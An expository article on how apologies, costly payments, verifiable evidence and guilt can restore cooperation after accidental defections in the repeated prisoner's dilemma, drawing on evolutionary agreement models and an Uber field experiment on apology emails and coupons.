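# Apology, explanation and communication as ways to restore cooperation after errors

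## Why an accident is hard to tell from a deliberate defection

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties who deal with each other many times. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. This threat works only if players respond to each other's defections, which is also why errors are harmful. If a payment bounces, a message gets lost or someone presses the wrong key, the partner sees a defection but not the intention to cooperate, and retaliates.

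Much of the research on this problem concerns how fast the injured player should retaliate and when to stop. The player who made the mistake can also act, by compensating the partner, saying that the mistake was unintended, explaining how it happened, or proving that it was an accident. Whether any of these restores cooperation depends on the partner's reasons for believing it. According to earlier experiments cited in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, both for people and for large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots).

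### The donation game

The donation game is a simple prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, while a player who defects does nothing. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated apologies in this game with b = 2 and c = 1. With these values, two cooperators earn 1 each per round and two defectors earn 0. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the partner loses 1. The joint payoff is therefore 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does.

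The continuation probability is the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet for another. Han and colleagues set it at 0.9, so a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average. At the end of any round, the players can expect 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 more, however long they have already played. Cooperation is worth protecting because a deliberate defection gains 1 at once, but if the partner then stops cooperating for good, each player loses 1 a round over those 9 rounds.

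Noise is a known chance that the action carried out, or the action seen, differs from the one intended. A defection is accidental when the player meant to cooperate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added noise to a laboratory game by having the computer reverse each move with probability 1/8. Players were told when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so only the player who defected by accident knew that it was an accident.

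### What one error costs

Suppose that Ada and Ben have been cooperating and Ada defects by accident. What happens next depends on their strategies. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A grim player cooperates until either player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The table gives Ada's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

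| Round | Tit-for-tat pair | Joint payoff | Grim pair | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | C, C | 2 | C, C | 2 |
| Ada's error | D, C | 1 | D, C | 1 |
| First round after | C, D | 1 | D, D | 0 |
| Second round after | D, C | 1 | D, D | 0 |
| Third round after | C, D | 1 | D, D | 0 |

The tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each punishing the other's last defection. They lose 1 unit of joint payoff a round, or about 9 over the expected 9 further rounds. Ada loses about 5.2 of this and Ben about 3.8, because Ben is the next to defect. She therefore has good reason to get a message to him before he does. The grim pair loses 2 units a round, or about 18 in all.

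These sums assume only one error. A second accident can end a tit-for-tat feud or turn it into mutual defection. Over a very long game, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. This holds for any error rate above zero, though the even split takes longer to emerge when errors are rarer. Their joint payoff averages 1, half that of steady cooperation. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low.

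Accidental errors can also reduce cooperation when people face a tit-for-tat partner. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had participants give a partner between 0 and 10 coins a round, each worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver. The partner was in fact a program that returned whatever it had received in the previous round. In the noisy versions, the computer took two coins off a gift in 8 of the 53 rounds. Participants gave an average of 7.6 coins without noise and between 4.6 and 5.5 with it, although the instructions had warned them that gifts would sometimes change. Giving fell even when the noise reduced only the participants' own gifts and never the partner's. The program matched the smaller gift, and the participants then gave less in response.

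People are slower to retaliate than either rule in the table. In Fudenberg and colleagues' treatment with b/c = 2, players who had seen only cooperation kept cooperating 63% of the time after their partner's first defection. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Once they had begun to punish, though, they returned to cooperation in only 18% of the rounds the researchers checked for it. Most of the damage from an accident therefore depends on what the wronged player believes before first retaliating.

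### How likely is an accident?

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a well-informed partner should hold. Write e for the error rate and q for the chance, before the move, that the player intended to defect. An observed defection can arise in two ways: the player meant to cooperate and slipped, with probability (1 − q)e, or meant to defect and succeeded, with probability q(1 − e). Hence

P(accident | defection) = (1 − q)e / [(1 − q)e + q(1 − e)].

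The probability that an observed defection was an accident depends on how often the partner intends to defect. If errors reverse one in eight intended moves (e = 1/8) and the partner intends to defect 10% of the time, the probability is 0.1125/(0.1125 + 0.0875), or about 0.56. If the partner intends to defect half the time, it drops to about 0.13.

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) shows that after one defection, an accident is the likelier cause only if the chance of intended cooperation exceeds 1 − e, where e is the error rate. This means the partner must intend to defect less often than errors occur. For a given chance of intended defection, q, an accident is therefore a less plausible explanation when the partner rarely makes mistakes. If q stays at 10% while the error rate falls from 1/8 to 1/20, the chance that a given defection was an accident falls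 from 0.56 to 0.32.

Fudenberg and colleagues' data suggest which values of q are realistic. At b/c = 2, their subjects cooperated in 75% of first rounds and in 49% of all rounds. A stranger's defection in round one has about a 0.30 chance of being an accident if the chance of intended cooperation is 75%, and about a 0.12 chance if it is 49%. A defection by a partner with a long record of cooperation is more likely to be an accident than either estimate suggests.

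Waiting for the partner's next move helps to tell an accident from a deliberate defection. Suppose the partner either always means to cooperate or always means to defect, and the prior probability of the cooperative type is 0.9. One defection lowers that probability to 0.56. A second in a row lowers it to 0.16, while a cooperative move brings it back to 0.9. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, built a program on this idea. It learned the opponent's habits and did not treat a departure from them as deliberate unless it persisted. Their best version finished third of 165 entries in a 2005 tournament with 10% noise, behind two entries that gained points from teams of accomplice programs.

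Au and Nau calculated that a 200-round game at that noise level has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, so even repeated defections can be accidental. Mahadew and Shock paired two simulated agents that both inferred intentions from noisy moves. At an error rate of 5%, the pair cooperated well, and better than agents that took every move at face value. Between 10% and 15%, a range that includes the 1/8 rate of the laboratory experiments, their cooperation collapsed to about a quarter of rounds. Errors set off retaliation, which gave each agent real evidence that the other was hostile, and these beliefs became self-reinforcing.

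### What forgiveness leaves unsolved

Ben could forgive some defections without asking what caused them by playing generous tit-for-tat, which means cooperating after a defection with a fixed probability p. If p is too high, a selfish partner will take advantage. In the running example, one more act of cooperation lowers the partner's payoff by 1 but raises the chance that Ben cooperates next round by 1 − p, which is worth 0.9 × 2 × (1 − p) to the partner. A selfish partner keeps cooperating only while this gain exceeds 1, so p must stay below about 0.44. Errors multiply the gain by 1 − 2e because they weaken the link between what one player intends and what the other does next. At e = 1/8, the limit on p falls to 0.26.

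That is still a lot of forgiveness. If no further errors occur, two players with p = 0.26 lose about 2 units of joint payoff after an accident, while two strict tit-for-tat players lose 9. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the generous player to exploitation. Van Lange and colleagues saw the benefit in people. When the program returned one coin more than it had received, noise no longer significantly reduced giving.

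But a fixed rate of forgiveness applies to every defection, whether accidental or deliberate. Against a player who forgives with probability p = 0.26, a partner who always defects receives the benefit of 2 in about a quarter of rounds without ever cooperating in return. The safe rate also falls as errors become more common, which is when honest partners most need forgiveness.

In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) computed payoffs for 100-round games in which players move in turn, with b = 3, c = 1 and a 5% error rate. Their "Forgiver" strategy punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, whatever the partner has done in the meantime.

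| Rule | Payoff against a copy of itself | Payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 | −36.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 |
| Grim | 28.1 | 9.5 |

The first column's ranking is the reverse of the second's. In simulations with b = 3, 77% of populations settled into a cooperative mixture that Forgiver dominated. At b = 2, the value in the running example, only 33% did, and 52% ended up grim. Zagorsky and colleagues derived a condition under which constant defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers in an endless game, b/c > (2 + e − e²)/(1 − 2e). This condition fails at every error rate when b/c = 2.

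Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment gave deliberate defectors a chance to exploit their partners' leniency, though few did so in a 90-minute session. Some subjects said that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that the partner would put it down to error. The researchers estimated that about 1% followed this plan in the b/c = 2 treatment, a share too small to distinguish from zero. The most profitable strategy they examined in that treatment opened with a defection and relied on the partner's leniency. It would have earned about 5% more than the best cooperative strategy, but nobody used it.

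Players can also repair some of the damage through their moves alone. A contrite tit-for-tat player who defects by mistake keeps cooperating while the other player retaliates once. If Ada does this, Ben defects once, sees her cooperate and goes back to cooperating, and the pair loses about 1 unit after the accident. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity was highly effective among players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly among players who had. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers another rule that corrects errors and resists repeated exploitation, assuming both players perceive their payoffs without uncertainty. Contrition does not work with a grim partner, who keeps defecting whatever Ada does next. Han and colleagues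 consider contrition an inefficient way to apologise and argue that it would be more natural to settle the matter before the next round.

### Three signals the erring player can send

To settle whether her defection was an accident, Ada has to change Ben's estimate of what she intended. There is good evidence that this estimate is the obstacle. When Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) showed players each other's intended moves in *It's the thought that counts*, cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. Ada can't show Ben her intended move, so she has to rely on signals. A signal is credible if a player who defected on purpose could not send it or would not find it worth sending.

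Under Bayes' rule, the signal's effect on Ben's estimate depends on how often deliberate defectors also send it. In the pessimistic case, Ben initially gives an accident a probability of 0.125. Assuming every player who slips sends the signal, his estimate stays at 0.125 if every deliberate defector sends it too, rises to 0.59 if one in ten does, and rises to 1 if none does.

In a costly apology, the apologiser gives up something of value, for example by paying the injured party. The apology is credible when the apologiser gives up more than a deliberate defector would gain from being forgiven. In simulations by Han and colleagues, apologies worked only when they were costly enough.

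Cheap talk consists of messages that require no sacrifice from the sender, commit the sender to nothing and give the listener no way to check them. Such a message is credible only if a deliberate defector would gain nothing by sending it. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who claims, truthfully or not, to have been too busy or too sick to help. A liar would also benefit from being forgiven, so the excuse alone doesn't show whether the failure to help was deliberate.

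Verifiable evidence is information that a player can withhold but not forge. It is a credible sign of an accident when a deliberate defector would not have it. For example, a network log of an outage can clear someone who never answered an email, provided that they could not have caused the outage themselves. Where such logs are easy to produce, failing to produce one makes the lack of a reply look deliberate.

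Real apologies often mix these elements. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War. A salvo landed during a quiet spell, and both sides took cover. A German soldier then climbed onto his parapet, shouted that his side was very sorry, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the British believed him because the apology fitted the German infantry's past behaviour. In Bayes' rule, this means q was already low. The words alone would have been easy to say, but he risked being shot by standing in full view of armed men who had just come under fire.

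## Paying for a mistake: apology in models of long-term agreements

After defecting by accident, Ada can pay Ben before the next round. With b = 2 and c = 1, the accident leaves her with 2 and him with −1. If she then pays him γ, she ends the round with 2 − γ and he ends it with γ − 1. A payment of 2 leaves Ben with 1, which is what he would have earned had she cooperated. He has then lost nothing, so it matters much less whether he thinks she meant to defect. The danger is that people who defect on purpose will treat the payment as a fee for defecting.

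Two evolutionary models examine when this happens: a 2013 model by Han and colleagues, and its successor in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015). Both use the donation game with noise and let players make an agreement before they start.

### How the agreement works

Before the first round, a player can propose that both cooperate in every round. Proposing costs ε, which the two share if both propose. If the partner accepts, a player who defects while the other cooperates owes the partner an apology payment, γ. Paying it keeps the agreement in force. A player who refuses to pay breaks the agreement and owes compensation, δ, instead. The error rate is α.

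Players using the strategy of most interest propose an agreement, intend to cooperate throughout, and pay γ after defecting by accident. In the 2013 model, they refuse to play with anyone who rejects the proposal, and both players then earn 0. A broken agreement also ends the relationship.

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100. A randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other's lead in payoff and β = 0.1. This probability is 0.5 when their payoffs are equal and 0.73 when the other player leads by 10. Players also switch to a random strategy, but so rarely that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next appears. All players therefore nearly always use the same strategy, and a long-run share of 75% means that the whole population uses that strategy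 75% of the time.

### Why the payment must exceed the cost of cooperating

Consider a player who defects in every round and apologises every time. Against a partner who accepts each apology, this player earns b − γ a round. A cooperator in the same position would earn b − c. Defecting and paying is therefore the worse habit only if

b − γ < b − c, which means γ > c.

A cheat and a player in a cooperating pair both receive the benefit b, so it drops out of the comparison between them. With b = 2 and c = 1, a cheat who pays 0.5 earns 1.5 a round, more than the 1 earned by each player in a cooperating pair, and the victim loses 0.5. If the cheat pays 1.5, the cheat and the victim each earn 0.5.

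The cost of proposing raises the bound slightly, because a cheat can leave the proposing to others. Suppose half the population proposes and cooperates, and the other half accepts proposals, defects and pays. In a single round without errors, a proposer earns b − c − ε/2 from another proposer and γ − c − ε from a cheat. A cheat earns b − γ from a proposer and nothing from another cheat, since neither proposes. Overall, proposers do better when γ > c + 3ε/4, which is about 1.19 at the 2015 model's ε of 0.25. In a longer game, the players spread the cost of one proposal over many rounds. Han and colleagues' version of the condition, with ε = 1, ten expected rounds and a 5% error rate, gives a bound of 1.08.

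A payment above this bound does not prove that a defection was an accident. At γ = 1.5, a player who always defects still makes 0.5 a round by apologising, which is better than losing the partner and making nothing. In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) set a stricter test. In their signalling model, an apology must cost more than an exploiter gains from one round of exploitation and less than an honest player expects from future cooperation. In the running example, those limits are 2 and 9. The lower limit is b instead of c because their exploiter compares paying with being dropped, whereas the evolutionary models require only that cheats earn less than cooperators, so that fewer players copy them. Payments between 1 and 2 meet the evolutionary condition, but a committed defector would still gain by making them.

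### Three cheats and what defeats them

Han and colleagues' names for the cheats can be misleading, since their "fake apologiser" never apologises. The payoffs below follow from the formulas in their paper for b = 2, c = 1, γ = 2, δ = 2.5, ε = 1, a 5% error rate and ten expected rounds. For comparison, when two apologisers have an agreement, each averages 0.90 a round.

| Cheat | Conduct | Payoff per round against an apologiser with an agreement | What defeats it |
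|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defector | Rejects agreements and always defects | 0 | Apologisers refuse to play without an agreement |
| Fake apologiser | Accepts, defects and refuses to pay γ | −0.20 | The compensation δ |
| Fake committer | Accepts, defects and pays γ every time | 0.05 | An apology payment above c |

At these values, a fake committer does an apologiser very little harm. The apologiser averages 0.85 a round against a fake committer, almost as much as against an honest partner, because the payment of 2 covers the whole loss.

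A pure defector can be kept out only if the cost of an agreement, ε, is low enough to make proposing one worthwhile. This requires ε < 2(b − c)(1 − 2α)/(1 − ω), where ω is the continuation probability. Here the limit is 18 and the actual cost is 1. The compensation δ needs to rise with the apology γ, since a larger apology increases the temptation not to pay it.

Han and colleagues then removed the agreement by setting ε and δ to zero. An injured player could still end the relationship if the partner refused to apologise, but the partner owed nothing for refusing.

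| Strategy | Long-run share with agreements | Long-run share without |
|---|---|---|
| Apologiser | 75% | 23% |
| Fake apologiser | 6% | 48% |
| Pure defector | 10% | 18% |
| Fake committer | 5% | 8% |
| Unconditional cooperator | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperator who never pays for accidents | not included | 2% |

Most of the difference comes from the fake apologiser. Without δ, it averages 1.05 a round against an apologiser, while apologisers average 0.95 with each other. Apologisers with agreements also did better than tit-for-tat, its generous variant and "win-stay, lose-shift", a rule that repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They kept this lead at error rates up to 20%, and defectors took over when Han and colleagues removed these apologisers.

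The comparison depends partly on the 2013 model's use of average payoff per round to measure success. A fake apologiser's relationship with an apologiser usually ends after one round, so the cheat earns only about 2 units in total, whereas an apologiser earns about 9.5 over ten rounds with an honest partner. The average is a reasonable measure where a cheat can quickly find another victim, but the total matters more where partners are hard to replace, and apologies should then need less support from an agreement. However, Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the pair keeps playing after a break, with both defecting, so the scoring may not fully explain the comparison.

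### How much is too much

The 2015 model counts total payoffs and gives players more options after an agreement fails: they can stop playing, cooperate, defect, copy the partner's last move or do its opposite. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues first ran the model without apologies, so any defection ended the agreement and the defector lost δ. The most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated until an agreement broke and then defected for good. Despite this revenge, players cooperated about 60% of the time in the version where they always carried on playing, more than they did without agreements.

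Without apologies, however, frequent errors end most agreements early. At a 10% error rate, the probability that two players who both mean to cooperate do so in a given round is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a 0.9 chance of another round, their agreement lasts an average of 1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.9), or about 3.7 rounds, of an expected ten. At a 1% error rate, it lasts about 8.5. If both apologise for every slip, it lasts the whole game. Apologies therefore prolong agreements more when errors are common.

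Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues added apologies to their model with δ = 4. When the apology payment γ was below c, players who defected and apologised took over, and cooperation fell below the level that agreements achieved without apologies. When γ was at least c, honest apologisers became the most successful players, and they did best with payments between c and δ.

An apology can be worth making even when its cost, γ, is higher than the compensation, δ. After a mistake, Ada can either pay γ to apologise or refuse and pay δ. Apologising also saves the agreement, which may be worth several more rounds of cooperation. In simulations with a 10% error rate and players carrying on after a break, apologisers kept their lead until γ reached about 7. Beyond that, taking revenge without apologising was again the better strategy.

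The lead ends because an apologiser is at a disadvantage against an honest player who never apologises. The apologiser pays γ for each of its own slips but receives only δ when the other player slips, so the disadvantage grows with every unit of γ above δ. This is offset by the benefit when two apologisers meet, since they keep their agreement for the whole game. In a calculation with just these two strategies, in equal numbers and at the same error rate, the two effects balance when γ is about 8.8. The other strategies in the simulation lower this value somewhat.

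Agreements also made larger apologies worthwhile in the 2013 model. Without an agreement, the best payment for apologisers levelled off as b/c rose, and paying more than that reduced their numbers. With an agreement, the best payment was much higher and kept rising with b/c.

Forgiveness without payment was a poor substitute for a paid apology. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues modelled players who, after a defection, stayed in the agreement with a fixed probability and asked for nothing in return. This helped only when the benefit of cooperation was at least about three times its cost. At lower benefits, players did worse the more often they forgave.

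### Payments the victim receives and costs that nobody receives

A payment to Ben moves money between the players without destroying any. In the accident round, the joint payoff is (b − γ) + (γ − c) = b − c, whatever the size of γ. Ada could also show regret by accepting a round of retaliation or by burning money (giving it up without anyone receiving it). The table adds up the payoffs from the accident round and the next one, assuming the game continues.

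| Response to Ada's accident | Ada | Ben | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben forgives and Ada pays nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ada pays Ben 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben defects once while Ada cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ada burns 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the accident, each player would have earned 2. In each of the last three rows, Ada gives up 2 units compared with free forgiveness, but only the payment fully compensates Ben and keeps the joint payoff the same as under forgiveness.

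The difference grows over a long relationship. Two honest players with the same error rate pay each other equally often, so their payments cancel out on average and γ does not affect what they earn. If they instead burned 2 units after each accident, each would lose 0.18 per round at a 10% error rate, which is a fifth of their average payoff of 0.9.

Sasaki and Uchida (2026) note that researchers usually regard punishment as wasteful for a similar reason, because its costs offset its benefits. In their own model, though, punishment can be productive if it is efficient enough. Expelling the offender is also costly. *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, a short paper by the team behind the 2015 model, extends the work to groups that can exclude members who defect. Cooperators preferred not to exclude anyone for long unless exclusion had a very low cost and the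 rules required no compensation. In the simulations, society stayed cooperative only when defectors paid immediately to repair the damage.

An apology can seem more sincere when it costs the apologiser money, even if the victim receives none of it. Ohtsubo and Watanabe told 42 students that a partner, who was fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. Every student then received the same handwritten apology, but half learned that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it. These students rated the apology as more sincere, and only 1 of 21 sent a complaint, compared with 7 of 21 who received the free apology. The groups were small, but because the students received none of the fee, the design separates the effect of the apologiser's sacrifice from the effect of compensation.

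*The evolution of punishment and apology* (Okamoto and Matsumura, 2000) had already modelled apology as a costly act. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could respond to a defection with a punishment signal or an apology signal. Okamoto had primates in mind, for whom approaching a former opponent risks another attack. A strategy that used both signals could resist invasion under certain conditions. In simulations it could dominate when the cost of punishing was low, or when the cost of being punished or of apologising was high. The cost of apologising had the clearest effect. The strategy could also dominate when one player was socially superior and the two faced different costs.

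One advantage of burning money is that it gives the victim no reason to provoke accidents or invent them. If the victim receives the money instead and γ exceeds b, he earns more from a defection and an apology than from cooperation. With the 2015 model's parameters and γ = 4, Ben would make 3 from Ada's accident but only 1 from her cooperation.

### Guilt as a partial replacement for cost

An apology can also be credible because it is hard to fake. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) studied guilt as a source of this credibility. Their guilt-prone players begin by cooperating, apologise whenever they defect, and cooperate again with a partner whose apology convinces them. Fakers always defect and always apologise. Apologies from guilt-prone players always convince, while each apology from a faker convinces with probability p. Apologising lowers the apologiser's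 payoff by k, which nobody receives.

Their payoffs are those of the running example with 1 added to each, so the two can be compared directly. Suppose that players make no errors and the continuation probability is n. A guilt-prone pair gains 1 a round over mutual defection, or 1/(1 − n) in all. A faker gains 2 a round from a guilt-prone partner until an apology fails, which takes 1/(1 − np) rounds on average, and pays k in every round. Fakers therefore cannot invade a guilt-prone population if

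k > 2(1 − n)/(1 − np) − 1.

If fakers always succeed (p = 1), the condition becomes k > 1, which is the earlier bound with c = 1. Rosenstock and O'Connor used n = 0.95, which gives an average of 20 rounds. Then, if fakers succeed 95% of the time, the required cost falls from 1 to about 0.03, and below p = 0.947 honest players need no cost. A small chance of detection lowers the required cost this much because a faker has to pass the test after every defection. Someone who passes 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

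A strategy that can resist invasion may still be unlikely to evolve. To measure how likely guilt-proneness was to evolve, Rosenstock and O'Connor started 10,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of guilt-prone players, fakers, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with a 1% error rate. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, more populations ended up guilt-prone at a cost k of 0.4 than at any other cost tried. The best cost fell to 0.2 when fakers succeeded 90% of the time. When apologies were harder to fake than that, any cost reduced the number of guilt-prone populations.

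These best costs are far below the payments that succeeded in the agreement models, partly because the money is wasted, so honest apologisers never get it back from each other. The guilt-prone strategy also apologises after every defection, including retaliation against a real defector, so high costs reduce its payoff more than they would if it apologised only for accidents. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that making apologies more expensive for fakers alone helped, as a suspicious partner might do by demanding more from someone who seems insincere.

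How low p is among real people is uncertain. Rosenstock and O'Connor cite evidence that people place some trust in signs of guilt when deciding whether to forgive. But guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture, so it can be faked at least sometimes.

### If a defection goes unnoticed

Both agreement models allow errors in what players do but assume that everyone sees each action correctly. When Ada defects, both players know it and agree on who owes the payment γ. If Ben notices only a share s of defections, a fake committer can keep quiet about the rest and earns b − sγ a round. Cheating is then unprofitable only if γ exceeds c/s. With c = 1, Han and colleagues' payment of 2 is enough only if Ben notices more than half of the defections.

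An honest player who admits every accident would also pay more often than a cheat who waits to be caught, so raising γ to deter the cheat makes each honest admission more expensive. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) studies a related problem in groups where players help those with a good reputation. When observers often mistake defection for cooperation, the most efficient stable norms can include costly punishment. This agrees with the calculation for payments, in which rarer detection requires a heavier sanction.

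### If nobody can enforce the payment

The agreement models also assume that players pay the money they owe. Krellner and Han (2023), in *Words are not Wind*, object that defectors will be reluctant to pay and that forcing them to may require a powerful authority. States can enforce written contracts, but not informal promises such as one to meet for coffee.

This objection is more serious for δ than for γ. If Ben will otherwise stop cooperating, paying a γ of 2 benefits Ada even without a court, because the rest of the relationship is worth 9 to her. A fake apologiser who has already broken the agreement has no future with this partner to protect, and so no reason to pay δ. In the 2013 comparison, δ made the difference between 75% and 23%.

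One way to enforce payment for a mistake is to make further cooperation depend on it. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) studies long-term contracts that players must enforce themselves. In the arrangement it describes, a player who deviates pays the other a fine, and normal play resumes. If the deviator refuses to pay, the pair plays one round of punishment, after which the deviator can return to normal play by paying a lower fine. The threat works because the relationship survives a refusal, so the deviator still has something to gain by paying later.

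Krellner and Han use reputation instead. In their model, players promise to cooperate without agreeing on any compensation, and the rest of a population of 100 watches them. Observers think well of players who keep an agreement and badly of those who break one, and they ignore conduct outside agreements. Players then make agreements only with partners they trust. If observers misread 5% of actions, about 95% of them think well of a player who keeps agreements and about 5% think well of one who breaks them. The strategy was highly successful in simulations, even though observers judged separately and could disagree. It still requires everyone to know that an agreement exists. The model also has no equivalent of γ, so a player who broke an agreement by accident could not pay to restore their reputation.

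### If payment does not bring forgiveness

In the main simulations of both models, Ben always continues the agreement once Ada has paid. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting players differ both in the payment they offer as an apology and in the payment they require before forgiving. Players who required more than they would offer always did badly. Successful players offered payments in the same range as before and accepted equally large payments from others. Payment and forgiveness mattered less when the benefit of cooperation was very low relative to its cost.

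This explains why an unforgiving strategy would lose ground in a population that learns by imitation, but it does not show that a particular victim will accept the money. Rosenstock and O'Connor likewise build apologising and forgiving into a single strategy, and acknowledge that their model does not explain how the two became linked.

Payment can make sense even when forgiveness is uncertain. If Ben would otherwise defect for good, Ada risks γ to save a relationship worth 9, so a payment of 2 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of renewed cooperation by more than 2/9, or about 22 percentage points. Whether real payments raise it that much is an empirical question, both for customers whom a firm has let down and for the language-model agents in *From Apology to Action* (2026), which could add compensation to their apologies.

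## Apologies from firms and doctors to the people they let down

A passenger whose ride arrives late has much the same problem as Ben, because she can't tell whether the company was careless or the traffic was bad. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) modelled what someone in her position can learn from an apology. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory on 1.5 million Uber riders.

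### What a customer can learn from an apology

In the version of the model behind the Uber experiment, a company is either good or bad. The company knows which it is, but the customer can only estimate the chance that it is good. The quality of a ride depends partly on the company's type and partly on outside events such as the weather, and the customer can't tell how much each contributed. After a bad ride, the company decides whether to apologise. The customer revises her estimate, then learns how good her alternative is, such as a rival company or public transport. She stays if the company still looks better.

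Like Ada, the company gains from apologising if the profit from keeping the customer, multiplied by how much the apology raises the chance that the customer stays, exceeds the cost of the apology.

An apology should improve the customer's estimate of a company only if good companies apologise more often than bad ones. Ho's theory gives three conditions under which this can happen: apologising is less of a burden for good companies, they gain more from keeping the customer, or they fail in different situations from bad ones. Halperin and colleagues expect the gain from keeping the customer to matter most with repeat customers, who eventually recognise a bad company and leave. The price condition for Ada's payment depends on a similar difference in how much the two types value the future.

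The effect also depends on how uncertain the customer is about the company. If good companies apologise twice as often as bad ones, an apology raises her estimate of the probability that the company is good from 0.5 to 0.67, but from 0.95 only to 0.97. Apologies should therefore work best early in a relationship, before she has made up her mind.

A company can also mean well and be bad at its job. Suppose a customer's ride to the airport is late, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the company is well-meaning but unskilled, a 40% chance that it is skilled but careless, and a 20% chance that it is both well-meaning and skilled but was unlucky. If only well-meaning companies apologise, an apology raises her estimate of the chance that the company is well-meaning from 60% to 100% and lowers her estimate of the chance that it is skilled from 60% to 33%.

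Careless companies could copy the apology without spending anything, so something has to deter them. In Ho's account, the customer responds to an apology by replacing the company's airport rides with different work, such as trips within the city. A company that stays silent keeps the airport rides. If those are more profitable, a careless company prefers silence, while a well-meaning one that knows it is bad at airport rides is content to switch.

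An apology can also serve as a promise. Suppose that 10% of a good company's rides run late and 40% of a bad one's, and that customers forgive an apologetic company once but leave if its next ride is late. If both companies apologise, the good one keeps 90% of its customers through the next ride and the bad one keeps 60%. If either would keep 75% by staying silent, only the good company gains by apologising. This depends on customers carrying out their threat to leave, but a customer has little reason to do so once the apology has convinced her that the company is good. Halperin and colleagues suggest that emotions such as anger may make people leave anyway.

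Ho tested the theory with a variant of the trust game, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another, who may or may not repay the trust. Communication affected play in ways consistent with the theory. But Ohtsubo and Watanabe, who described the experiment before it was published, report that free apologies helped and that how much an apology cost made no significant difference. The experiment therefore gave little support to the prediction that costlier apologies work better, a prediction the Uber study could test on a far larger scale.

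### Words and coupons after a late Uber ride

The experiment ran in six of Uber's largest US markets in 2017. A trip counted as late if it overran the app's initial estimate by more than a set margin, usually 10 to 15 minutes. About 5% of trips in each city were expected to be that late. An hour after a late trip, Uber sent the rider one of seven emails or, in the control group, no email. One email had only a $5 coupon for a future trip. The others had a basic apology, an apology that admitted fault or an apology that promised to do better, each with or without the coupon.

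The table compares riders' later spending with the control group's, after adjusting for their past use of Uber and the place and time of the trip. Halperin and colleagues calculated net spending by subtracting the value of any coupons used.

| Email | Change over 7 days | Change over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Apology admitting fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Apology promising improvement | −0.2% | −1.4% |
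| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Apology admitting fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Apology promising improvement and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so chance could account for many of the individual figures. The pattern is clearer when the three messages are combined. The effect of words alone fell significantly between the first week and day 84, and was negative by then, while the effect of an apology with a coupon did not decline significantly. In the first week, adding a basic apology to the coupon made no difference.

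Halperin and colleagues conclude that money works better than words, but the difference is small and depends on the measure. Without statistical adjustments, average net spending in the first week was $45.42 in the control group, $45.75 after words alone and $45.74 after a coupon alone. Coupons did bring more riders back. Of those who received only a coupon, 68.0% took another trip that week, compared with 67.4% of the control group and 67.2% of those who received only words. In a separate comparison of similar riders, they estimated that a very late trip reduces later spending by 5–10%. A gain of 1.5% recovers 15–30% of that loss.

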